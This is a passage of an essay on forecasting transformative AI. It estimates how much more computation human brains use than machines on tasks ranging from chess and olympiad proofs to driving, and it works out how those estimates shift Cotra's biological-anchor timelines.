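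Other physical jobs might need more compute. Barnett suggests assembling IKEA furniture as a test, because most people can do it but it requires careful handling of many small parts, which is beyond any crow. A human hand is harder to control than a wing or a beak, and a surgeon or a mechanic also needs understanding and planning. But under the economic rule, people can keep the most demanding jobs. If AI did 95% of all tasks and left people the 5% that need the most dexterity, output would rise at least twentyfold under the model's assumptions, even if AI only kept pace with workers.

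Bottlenecks also make the remaining work more valuable. As the tasks AI can do become cheap, a larger share of income goes to the tasks people still do. If most of these require good eyesight and skilled hands, developers will be willing to spend much more on compute to automate them. A forecaster might then be able to use a short list of tasks to predict when the transformation begins, but how far it goes would depend on the efficient tasks.

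### Bottlenecks in AI research

Supporters of the research threshold can accept nearly all of this. Cotra and Karnofsky claim that AI research produces better AI, which can then learn the other tasks, not that researchers do a large share of the world's work. Erdil and Barnett respond that the economy spends only a small fraction of its income on research. Some people argue that researchers are worth far more than they earn, because others use their discoveries without paying, but Erdil doesn't find this very plausible. However, wages don't settle the matter, because they measure what research is worth when people do it at its present speed.

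In the same model, AI would have to do about 54% of the tasks in AI research to make it ten times as fast under the favourable assumption, and 90% under the unfavourable one. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it might already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research. Automating that share would make research between 1.7 and 8 times as fast. AI research is a favourable case for a short list of tasks, since most of it is done on computers.

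AI research does need computing power, however. A reader of Cotra's update objected that it treats human labour as the main limit on AI research, when researchers often have to wait for computing power to run even small experiments. On two tests where AI had improved faster than forecasters expected, the best results came from fairly simple and mostly unoriginal techniques combined with a great deal of compute. In Cotra's example, AI developers cut ten years of work to one. Suppose that four of the ten years were spent waiting for experiments to run. Doing the other six years' work ten times as fast would take 0.6 years, so the project would take 4.6 years, and it would take at least four however fast the AI developers worked.

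AI researchers could shorten the wait for experiments by choosing better ones, learning more from small ones or designing faster chips. Davidson accounts for the shortage of compute for experiments by treating this compute as the equipment of software research. For research on computer hardware, he guesses that unlimited AI could speed up progress about 100-fold with no additional equipment, compared with a sixfold increase in output for the whole economy. If these guesses are roughly right, research has more room to speed up than the rest of the economy.

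Another reader doubted that faster research would lead as far as Cotra suggests. AI can easily search through small changes to existing designs, but these might bring only modest gains. Automating the rest of science might require a new kind of learning algorithm, and finding one would be much more like ordinary scientific research, with no clear set of options to search through.

Using the research threshold also changes how a forecaster has to calculate the timeline. One way is to lower the compute requirement to that of an AI researcher and then add the time from there to a transformed economy. The other, which Davidson uses, is to keep the requirement for the full list of tasks and let algorithms and hardware improve faster once AI starts to help with research. A forecaster who lowers the requirement, adds no time and also speeds up progress after that point counts the same benefit twice.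 In either case, the efficient tasks still have to be automated. Somebody has to develop a machine that can see and handle things well enough for physical work, and AI that has reached the research threshold can do much of that development.

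## What comparisons of brain and machine show, task by task

The case for a short list of tasks depends on overheads of 100 or 1,000, and so far those figures have mostly been guesses. For some tasks it is possible to do better, because somebody has built a machine that does them and we know roughly how much computation it uses. If a person takes t seconds over a task and uses a share s of the brain, the overhead is

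k = (s × F × t) / C

where C is the total FLOP the machine uses on the same task. For continuous tasks such as driving, t is one second.

Every human estimate here takes F to be 1e15 FLOP/s. Using another value from Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 would multiply or divide them all by the same factor, at most 100, so the order of the tasks is more reliable than any single figure. The share s is a bigger problem because a forecaster can count only the regions that seem to do the work, or can count the whole brain on the grounds that nobody can switch off the rest during a task. For most thinking tasks, the ranges below therefore run from a tenth of the brain to all of it.

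### Chess

Chess has the best data. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes tests from 2019 of Stockfish 8, a free chess program, which played about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. It matched Garry Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run about 70 million.

If Kasparov used between 1% and 100% of his brain, his brain compute was 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s, and his overhead was between about 1e5 and 1e7. The tests simulated old computers by limiting the number of positions searched but kept modern memory sizes, which slightly overstates the 486's performance. The author estimates that the error in the compute figures is under 50%, far smaller than the uncertainty about Kasparov's brain compute.

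An overhead measured with today's programs is only a lower bound, because somebody may find a method that needs less compute. In chess, the overhead of Kasparov's whole brain would be about 300 measured against Deep Blue, but about 15 million against Stockfish. Not all of that gap comes from better algorithms, since Deep Blue ran on 480 special chess chips and Moravec had to guess how many ordinary instructions their work was equivalent to. The tests that compare programs on ordinary computers show an algorithmic gain of two to three orders of magnitude.

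The overhead is high for chess even when the program is learned, whereas for a pocket calculator it depends on people having written the program by hand. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, reaches a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish needs about half as much compute for the same rating. So training can find a way to play chess with little compute, although the training itself takes far more compute than playing does.

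### Labelling pictures

The classifier in Carlsmith's vision estimate labels ten photographs a second with 1e10 FLOP/s. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and people use between 0.01% and 10% of it for this task, they use 1e11 to 1e14 FLOP/s, or 10 to 10,000 times as much as the classifier. The low end assumes that the visual cortex is a small part of the brain and that a hundredth of it does the labelling. The high end assumes that the whole visual cortex does.

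Bees offer a second comparison, with far fewer neurons. Zhang and colleagues (2004) trained honeybees to fly through a maze where they saw one picture and then chose among four: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Sugar water lay behind the matching picture. After three days and about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They did just as well when the right answer was a different picture of the same kind of thing, though training had rewarded only exact matches.

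A network by Lee and colleagues (2019) performs a similar task. Given one example from each of five categories, it sorts new 32-by-32-pixel photographs with 72.8% accuracy. The bees' 60% accuracy among four choices corresponds to roughly 55% among five, so the network does somewhat better, though perhaps on easier pictures.

A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Carlsmith's figures per neuron and per synapse put its brain at about 1.3e10 FLOP/s. If a third of the brain works on the problem for five seconds, which is a guess, each choice takes about 2e10 FLOP. The network's compute is also uncertain. Scaling down from a standard 18-layer network gives about 3e7 FLOP per picture, but this network's layers are unusually wide, and adding up their multiplications gives about 1e9. The bee's overhead, meaning its compute divided by the network's, is therefore between 20 and 700.

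This comparison is unfair to the bee in several ways. The bee was also flying, steering and remembering the way out, and it probably saw the pictures at only about 20 by 20 pixels. It may also need fewer neurons for the task than the estimate assumes. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* reports that bees solve visual puzzles with a scanning shortcut as they fly past a pattern. Still, bees have always depended on sight, yet their estimated overhead at this visual task is not near 1. One explanation is that sorting photographs is an unusual task for a bee, as chess is for a person.

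### Reading and listening

Erdil observes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. A person who reads 3.5 words a second needs about four hours to read the same text. In that time the whole brain uses 1.4e19 FLOP, and the 1% that Drexler assigned to translation uses 1.4e17 FLOP.

The machine in this comparison is gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them, its active parameters, on each token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). For each token, a network performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which is 7.2e9 FLOP for this model. Fifty thousand words are about 67,000 tokens, so processing them takes about 5e14 FLOP. Attention, the step in which the model refers back to earlier parts of the text,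 roughly doubles that for a document this long. With C at 1e15, the reader's overhead is between about 100 and 10,000. A careful human reader may understand the text better and will remember some of it a month later, so the overhead for equal understanding is probably lower.

For speech transcription, Drexler's share of 0.1% gives an overhead of 1,000 against Deep Speech 2, but only about 20 against Whisper, which is larger and more capable.

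### An olympiad paper in full

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good test of abstract reasoning because people and machines can take the same exam. Contestants, who are among the world's best school mathematicians, have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. NVIDIA officially entered a system in 2026, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens it used. The official graders gave the system full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its total of 30 out of 42 was one point above the cutoff for a gold medal.

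The system runs on versions of a model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. By the time it had found all six of the proofs it submitted, it had written about 707 million tokens:

2 × 5.5e10 × 7.07e8 = 7.8e19 FLOP

A contestant's whole brain, working for nine hours, uses

1e15 × 32,400 = 3.2e19 FLOP

The machine used an average of 1.9e19 FLOP for each of the four problems it solved, and a contestant who solves the same number uses 8e18. The brain's overhead, meaning its compute divided by the machine's, is 0.4, or 0.04 if only a tenth of the brain is at work. A gold medallist's brain is more efficient than this machine.

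The system used so many tokens because it wrote and checked many proofs. In the first round it makes up to 384 attempts at each problem, and it accepts a proof only if sixteen separate judgements agree. The system used 5.6 million tokens to produce the winning proof for Problem 1 and 227 million for Problem 2. If a contestant spends an hour and a half on each, the whole-brain overhead is about 9 on the first and 0.2 on the second. The system also let unfinished rounds run on after finding its proofs, and counting all 2.3 billion tokens it wrote over the whole competition lowers the overhead to 0.13.

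A much smaller model gives a very different answer. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, trained a model called SU-01, with about 3 billion active parameters, and set it the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has the same format. Its first attempt at a problem had a median length of 106,000 tokens:

2 × 3e9 × 1.06e5 = 6.4e14 FLOP

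Attention takes a lot of compute in a text that long and could raise the total to about 5e15 FLOP. With one attempt at each problem, SU-01 scored 15 points, enough for a bronze medal. The 340 human contestants had a median score of 6. The six attempts used 4e15 to 3e16 FLOP, so a person who earns the same 15 points in nine hours has an overhead between 100 and 8,000.

SU-01 can also criticise and rewrite its own proofs, and with many rounds of this it scored 35, equal to the best human contestant. Each round takes about 112,000 tokens. If we assume 100 rounds per problem, the exam would take 4e17 to 3e18 FLOP and the overhead would be between 1 and 80. The model took the exam unofficially, after the competition, and human experts recruited for the study graded the long runs.

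Competition problems with a short numerical answer are easier. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives contestants three hours for fifteen problems, or twelve minutes each. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b, at its highest reasoning setting and without tools, got 91.7% of the 2025 problems right. If it wrote between 20,000 and 50,000 tokens per problem, it used 2e14 to 6e14 FLOP on each, and a person's overhead is between about 100 and 4,000.

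So the overhead appears to fall as the problems get harder. A small model writes down solutions to easy problems at once but searches through many failed attempts on hard ones, so its compute rises much faster than the contestant's time. This is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument that the brain comes closest to an efficient method in demanding cases. Better search could undo the pattern, as it did in chess.

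### From competitions to work

Competition problems are guaranteed to have short solutions. In January 2026, AI systems began to solve open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but some turned out to have known solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites Problem 397, which had appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012. Others were open but minor and were solved with known methods. Competitions also have official graders. On Problems 3 and 6, NVIDIA's system and a separate jury of three leading models both gave credit to proofs that earned only one point from those graders. A researcher who relied on such a jury would have continued with a false result.

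Small models lose much of their advantage on tasks that look more like jobs. SU-01 scores 61.5% on olympiad-style science questions but 11.7% on a set designed to resemble research, where the much larger GPT-5.5 scores 36.7%. OpenAI's small model, which did very well on the AIME, completed only 38% of simulated airline customer service tasks at the same reasoning setting. An overhead of 1,000 measured on competition problems therefore can't be applied directly to the work of mathematicians, and even less to that of customer service staff.

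Programming has a test closer to real work. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs from public software projects, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The OpenAI model card gives gpt-oss-20b a score of 60.7%. If the model reads and writes between 100,000 and a million tokens per bug, it uses about 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP per bug fixed, allowing for failures. If a programmer who knows the project needs between fifteen minutes and an hour, the overhead is between about 10 and 3,000. The fixes were public before the model's training, so it may have seen some of them. Passing the tests is also only part of a programmer's job, which includes deciding what the software should do and maintaining the change for years.

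### When only the price is known

The developers of the strongest models don't publish the models' sizes, so a forecaster who wants to include them has to start from prices. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs puzzles to compare people with AI, publishes both scores and costs. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 99.9% on a set of games reserved for testing, at a cost of $18,817. That set is part of a total of 135 games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so the price was at least $139 per game.

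Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize also priced the energy their brains used as if it were electricity, at 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and got 0.067 cents per game. The machine costs about ten times as much as the person when measured against pay, and more than 200,000 times as much when measured against brain energy.

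Neither ratio is an overhead, because a tester is paid for an afternoon's time, and a model's price covers chips, buildings, staff, profit and perhaps part of the cost of training. Even the cost of chips is a poor guide to FLOP. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) estimates that serving a model of 4 billion parameters costs $0.10 per million tokens, or 8e16 FLOP per dollar. NVIDIA's olympiad system took 1,464 chip-hours to perform 7.8e19 FLOP, or about 1e16 FLOP per dollar at an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour. Each chip can perform about 2.5e15 FLOP/s, so the run used less than 1% of the chips' capacity. When a model writes one token at a time, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. A program that kept them busy would get nearly 2e18 FLOP per dollar.

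If nine-tenths of OpenAI's price pays for things other than computation, a dollar might buy as little as 1e15 FLOP. The $139 would then buy between 1.4e17 and 2.5e20 FLOP. A tester who spends ten minutes on a game uses 6e16 to 6e17 FLOP, so the overhead is between 0.0002 and 4. That range is too wide to be of much use, but it does not suggest that people use more computation on unfamiliar games than the best current machine does.

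Prices are more useful for following one task over time, and here they have fallen quickly. With simpler software that let it carry forward only its own notes, the same model scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,098. Keeping its earlier reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, and the model used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved with both setups. OpenAI found the same with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher with fewer tokens once it could keep a summary of what it had learned. The network was unchanged in both cases, so an overhead calculated before the change would have been too low only because the software discarded information.

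For an earlier ARC test made of coloured grids, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each. The Decoder later reported that the company Poetiq, by its own measurement, had reached 75% with GPT-5.2. The average human tester scores 60%, but every puzzle was solved by at least two testers. Whether the machine has passed human level therefore depends on whether a forecaster compares it with the average tester or with the testers as a group.

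### Driving and handling things

Nobody seems to have published a careful comparison for driving. Tesla's 2019 driving computer performs about 1.4e14 operations per second, though these are simpler than FLOP, and a person still has to supervise the car. Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, but the company says little about their hardware. If 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for driving and a driver uses 10% to 50% of the brain, both of which are guesses, the overhead is between 0.1 and 5.

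Handling objects is even less well documented. π0, a 2024 robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 3.3 billion parameters and can fold laundry. It uses roughly 1e13 FLOP/s to process a few camera images about twice a second. A person folding laundry might use 1e14 FLOP/s or more, so the overhead would be at least 10 if the robot were as quick and reliable as a person. It isn't, and there's no way to tell how much of the gap extra compute would close.

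Training data could explain much of the shortfall. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, fewer than the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. Language models needed thousands of times more text than any person reads before they became useful. If robots need a similar multiple of human experience, they have been trained on far too little data, and their clumsiness is weak evidence of how much compute a good robot needs to run. Robot developers have also had far less training compute than language model developers.

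At the other extreme, Fortune (2022) reported Opteran's claim that its navigation system, modelled on the brains of bees, needs only one kilobyte of memory. Much of how the system works was secret, and avoiding obstacles is only a small part of driving. But if the claim is right, at least one evolutionarily old sensorimotor skill needs very little hardware.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the machine's compute for each whole task, or per second for continuous ones. The bee's overhead uses the bee's own brain.

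| Task | Share of brain and time | Machine's FLOP | Overhead k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at Kasparov's level | 1–100%, per second | 7e7 | 1e5 to 1e7 |
| Labelling ten photographs | 0.01–10%, 1 second | 1e10 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Reading 50,000 words | 1–100%, 4 hours | 1e15 | 100 to 10,000 |
| Olympiad paper, bronze level | 10–100%, 9 hours | 4e15 to 3e16 | 100 to 8,000 |
| AIME problem | 10–100%, 12 minutes | 2e14 to 6e14 | 100 to 4,000 |
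| Fixing a software bug | 10–100%, 15 to 60 minutes | 1e15 to 1e16 | 10 to 3,000 |
| Transcribing speech | 0.1%, per second | 1e9 to 6e10 | 20 to 1,000 |
| Matching pictures (bee) | 33%, 5 seconds | 3e7 to 1e9 | 20 to 700 |
| Olympiad paper, gold level | 10–100%, 9 hours | 4e17 to 8e19 | 0.04 to 80 |
| Driving | 10–50%, per second | 1e14 to 1e15 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Unfamiliar puzzle game | 10–100%, 10 minutes | 1e17 to 3e20 (from price) | 0.0002 to 4 |

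The ranking only partly fits the idea that the brain is efficient at sensing and moving but wasteful at reasoning, which would put sensorimotor tasks at the bottom and abstract ones at the top. Chess and driving fit this pattern, but labelling photographs and transcribing speech have overheads in the same range as reading, programming and easier competition mathematics. Two of the three tasks at the bottom, gold-level proofs and unfamiliar games, are also abstract.

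How narrow a task is seems to explain the order better. Chess is narrow, and so is labelling photographs, which is only a small part of what people use their eyes for. Drivers, olympiad contestants and people faced with a new game have to deal with situations that nobody specified for them. Suppose a machine that did everything the visual cortex does needed 1,000 times as much compute as the classifier, or 1e13 FLOP/s. If the visual cortex uses 1% to 10% of the brain's compute, the overhead of seeing would be between 1 and 10, close to that of driving. Moravec would then be right about sight as a whole, even though labelling photographs, the one visual task that is easy to measure, gives a much higher figure.

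Reasoning may still move up the table, because programs that reason in words are only a few years old, and chess programs kept improving for decades after they first beat the world champion. Engineers have worked on machine vision for much longer, so it may have less room to improve. For now, the measurements support a discount of 100 or more for routine reasoning. They don't support one for hard, unfamiliar problems, which are a large part of what machines would need to solve in a forecast that counts on automated research.

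### What learning costs

The comparison is different for learning. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for training a single model is about 5e26 FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times the lifetime range of 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP for a brain. The gap in text is wider. A large language model trains on some 2,000 times as many words as a person could read in thirty years without stopping, and real people take in far fewer. If a young person hears and reads 1e7 words a year, the total by age 18 is about 2e8, roughly the length of 2,000 novels.

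The largest models know far more than any one person, so part of their training pays for breadth. SU-01 makes a closer match because it is small and specialised. It descends from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a family that Alibaba trained on about 3.6e13 tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so

6 × 3e9 × 3.6e13 = 6.5e23 FLOP

A human brain uses about 5.7e23 FLOP in eighteen years. The olympiad contestant and SU-01 have therefore used almost the same amount of compute, but the model has read more than 100,000 times as many words. This comparison still makes the model look more efficient than it was, because it also learned from 338,000 examples, many of them worked solutions written by a much larger model whose own training compute isn't counted. SU-01 also made about 200,000 attempts at problems in the last stage of its training, while a keen student who does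 ten a week for five years makes 2,600.

A brain can be inefficient at performing a kind of reasoning and still learn it with little compute. At 3.5 words a second, a person's brain uses about 3e14 FLOP per word, while SU-01 uses about 2.4e10 per word of its training, some 12,000 times less. Nearly all of the brain's compute is wasted if the task is just to extract a fact or apply a known rule. But some of it connects the new sentence with what the person already knows, so one explanation can teach as much as thousands of examples, and the brain needs far fewer words than the model. On these figures, the brain uses about 6e22 FLOP on all the words it meets in 18 years, around a tenth of the model's training total.

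Erdil suggests that the brain might manage this by being a very sparse network, one that uses and adjusts only a small part of itself at a time. It has to be sparse because a lifetime's computation is so little for 1e14 synapses. A conventional network with 1e14 parameters would need about 6e14 FLOP for every token it learned from, so a budget of 1e24 FLOP would run out after 1.7e9 tokens, or about one token for every 60,000 parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that language models make the best use of training compute with about twenty tokens for every parameter. Erdil thinks the brain may also generate practice material for itself and choose carefully what to spend its effort on.

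People don't always learn from less experience, though. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and about half as many per level on average. A few months earlier, ARC Prize had found that leading models often mistook a new game for one they knew from training. Working out the rules of a new game by trying things is learning in the ordinary sense, but Astra's parameters don't change while it plays. It picks up the rules in its working memory, using abilities it acquired in training. A person does much the same with abilities acquired in childhood, so the comparison is fair for the game itself, but it leaves out most of the machine's compute, which was used in training.

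## How far the choice moves the dates, and what the record since 2020 shows

A large change in the compute requirement becomes a much smaller change in the date, because effective compute grows by multiplication. Suppose it is E₀ today and grows by a factor g each year. A system whose training takes C FLOP then becomes affordable after

t = log(C / E₀) / log g

years. If a shorter list of tasks divides C by a factor R, the system becomes affordable sooner by

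log R / log g

years. E₀ drops out, so two forecasters who disagree about today's effective compute can still agree on how much the list matters.

Scott Alexander gives two values for g in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's later figures give 10.7-fold. The table applies both rates to three overheads. In the rows marked "proportional", training compute falls by the same factor as the overhead. In the others it falls by a larger factor, as it does for Cotra's neural-network anchors, because a smaller network also needs less data.

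| Overhead k | Effect on training | Training compute falls by | Years sooner at 3.6× | Years sooner at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Proportional | 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Neural network | 63 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | Proportional | 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | Neural network | 250,000 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | Proportional | 100,000 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | Neural network | 1e9 | 16.2 | 8.7 |

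The 3.6 may be too high for what Cotra expected. Alexander uses the same number for the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured, and Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 come to less. In Epoch AI's summary, spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half, and algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three. Multiplied together, these give

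1.41 × 1.32 × (1.26 to 1.41) = 2.3 to 2.6

a year. At 2.5, a factor of 1,000 is worth 7.5 years instead of 5.4. Growth before 2025 was faster in her model, because she expected developers to scale up their training runs quickly in those years.

### When growth slows

The same overhead delays the date by more years when effective compute grows slowly. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Once spending reaches the cap and grows only as fast as the economy, nearly all the growth has to come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Together they multiply effective compute by about 1.7 to 1.9 a year, so a factor of 1,000 takes 11 to 14 years. She also expected hardware prices to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. With algorithms alone, a factor of 1,000 takes about ten doublings at two to three years each, or 20 to 30 years. In her forecast,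 algorithmic progress eventually levels off too, and any requirement not met by then stays out of reach.

The choice of task matters most to forecasters who already expect a late date. A forecast of transformative AI around 2030 relies on fast growth in compute, so even a big disagreement about overhead shifts the date by only a few years. The same disagreement can shift a 2060s forecast by decades, because most of the remaining growth happens in the slow period.

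Today's rate probably can't last either. John Crox, whose 2025 report card on Davidson's model supplied Alexander's figures, estimates that spending is growing about 2.5-fold a year. He thinks this can continue only until around 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, the annual growth factor would fall from 10.7 to about 4.3, and an overhead of 1,000 would move the date by 4.7 years under a proportional anchor instead of 2.9. Algorithmic progress might slow too, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Automated research would instead raise g and shrink every difference between forecasts.

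### Why the anchors respond differently

Cotra derives her anchors in different ways, so an overhead doesn't reduce them all equally.

For the neural-network anchors, the amount of data needed grows with the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. An overhead of 1,000 therefore cuts the data by a factor of 1,000^0.8, or about 250, and training compute by a factor of about 250,000. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a fixed number of parameters, so only the compute per data point falls.

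The lifetime anchor falls in proportion to the overhead, provided that the smaller machine can learn from the same number of seconds.

The evolution anchor hardly involves the human brain. Cotra multiplies 1e16 seconds of evolution by about 1e21 animals and 1e4 FLOP/s per animal, her figure for a nematode, a worm with about 7,500 synapses. Showing that people waste computation on algebra doesn't change this product, but other arguments could still lower it. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* starts from the solar energy that reaches the Earth and converts it into computation at the human body's rate of computation per unit of energy. This gives an upper bound of 2e40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's median, which is a difference of about 1.3 years at 3.6-fold annual growth.

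The next table converts the medians in Cotra's report into dates, with and without an overhead of 1,000. For the short-horizon, long-horizon and genome anchors, her medians are within a factor of ten of those in Epoch AI's summary. The dates assume constant growth from GPT-3's training compute in 2020, about 1e23 FLOP. Growth would slow before the later dates, so those dates are too early.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | With k = 1,000 | Date at 3.6× | Date at 10.7× |
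|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 1e25 | 2029 → 2024 | 2025 → 2022 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 4e25 | 2034 → 2025 | 2028 → 2023 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3e30 | 2039 → 2033 | 2030 → 2027 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 1e29 | 2041 → 2031 | 2031 → 2026 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 4e32 | 2047 → 2037 | 2035 → 2029 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e41 | 2052 → 2052 | 2037 → 2037 |

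Cotra's overall median requirement lies within the medium-horizon anchor, so an overhead of 1,000 would bring her median date forward by about ten years at 3.6-fold growth, or about fourteen at 2.5-fold. Ten years is roughly the size of her 2022 revision, when she lowered her bar for transformative AI and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. But her figure for running compute already includes part of the overhead, so the full ten-year shift would double-count that part.

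Several dates in the last column have already passed. Dividing the anchors by 1,000 would have put transformative AI within reach in 2022 for the lifetime anchor and 2023 for the short-horizon anchor. With an overhead of 100,000, even the medium-horizon anchor would have done so by 2022. The economy hasn't transformed, so these combinations look wrong, unless developers had the compute and lacked something else, such as the right data. The overhead of chess can still be a million, but the lack of a transformation is evidence against an overhead that large for every task on the economic list.

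Cotra used the same kind of evidence in 2020. She gave no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, about the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program, and reduced the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. Dividing the requirements by 1,000 would move much more of the distribution into the range she had ruled out or given less probability.

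### Checking the data exponent

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, not with their 0.8th power. Jacob Hilton, discussing the paper, calculated that a network 100,000 times as large as those of the day would therefore need ten times as much training compute as Cotra had estimated, since 100,000^0.2 is 10. That pushes her dates back by a few years, but it also makes overheads more valuable. With an exponent of 1, an overhead of 1,000 cuts training compute by a factor of a million instead of 250,000, which is worth 10.8 years at the slower rate and 5.8 at the faster one. The change in exponent adds only about a year or less to the value of the overhead, so the exact exponent isn't worth much argument.

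In the same discussion, nostalgebraist (2022), a blogger who had posted the paper, pointed out an odd result in Cotra's model. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown developers how to get better results from the same compute, which should bring transformative AI closer. Cotra's model instead moves the date later, because she fixes the number of parameters at what a brain-sized network would have. In nostalgebraist's words, the model is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'", however capable the smaller ones become. Choosing tasks by the economic rule is one way to fix this, because the forecaster no longer waits for a brain-sized network if one a thousandth of the size can do the work.

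Cotra's report contains a worked case. She estimated what it would take to train a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed it would need to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and about 3e9 parameters, and that one data point would be an hour of play:

3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

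That is a billion times less than the formula gives for a brain-sized network with the same horizon. At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the run would have cost $200 million in 2020, and she thought this was why nobody had done it. GPT-4 took about the same amount of training compute in 2023, and in 2026 leading models still often misidentified an unfamiliar puzzle game as a familiar one. Their developers hadn't used the compute to train this one skill, so the estimate could still be right. But a forecaster who had used it to predict when general models would learn new games would have been several years too early.

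### When the training cost doesn't fall

An overhead in performing a task can leave training compute almost unchanged. Cotra's formula assumes that a small network needs little data, but developers often train small networks on far more than the twenty tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, because a small network is cheaper to run for millions of users. SU-01, the small olympiad model, descends from a network with about 3e9 active parameters that Alibaba trained on about 3.6e13 tokens, 600 times the 6e10 tokens recommended for that size.

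Suppose an overhead of 1,000 can be had only by training this way. The saving is then not 250,000 but

250,000 / 600 ≈ 420

which brings the date forward by 4.7 years at 3.6-fold growth and by 2.5 at 10.7-fold. SU-01 also learned from solutions that a much larger model had written. If small models can only reach a given level by learning from large ones, someone has to train the large one first, and the overhead only makes later copies cheaper.

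Cotra thought her lifetime anchor would most plausibly be right if a transformative model could be much smaller, needing only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, and could learn from data points a few seconds long. With 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, 3e10 parameters and a three-second horizon, her formula gives about 1e24 FLOP, the same as the brain's computation over a lifetime. She found a model this small quite unlikely, because it would mean that human designs are far more efficient than natural selection's. Supporters of the economic rule would answer that the brain did not evolve to do research, but the measured overheads support them only for routine reasoning.

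The horizon length can move the dates as much as the overhead can. Most jobs mix skills that a learner can practise every second with skills whose results take months to appear, and Cotra modelled the mixture with a single number, q. A share q of the data points last one second, a share q of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 80% and 4.4 years if q is 20%. This roughly 150,000-fold difference moves the dates by 9.3 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 5.0 years at 10.7-fold, about as much as an overhead of 1,000 does for a neural-network anchor.

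The right value of q depends partly on how well a job tolerates weak strategy. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game takes twenty or more. It fought so well that it could win with mediocre long-term plans. A forecaster can use a short horizon for a list of jobs like that, but perhaps not for a list that includes running a research programme for five years.

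### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. Alexander puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. He thinks Cotra got most of the model right. Progress did come from larger training runs, and her figures for spending and hardware prices were close to what happened. She did not account for training runs getting longer, which was a smaller error in the same direction.

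Alexander is right that most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's later estimate is about 200%. If she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, this difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between her forecast and 10.7-fold, measured in orders of magnitude. If she expected 2.5-fold, it accounts for a little under 60%.

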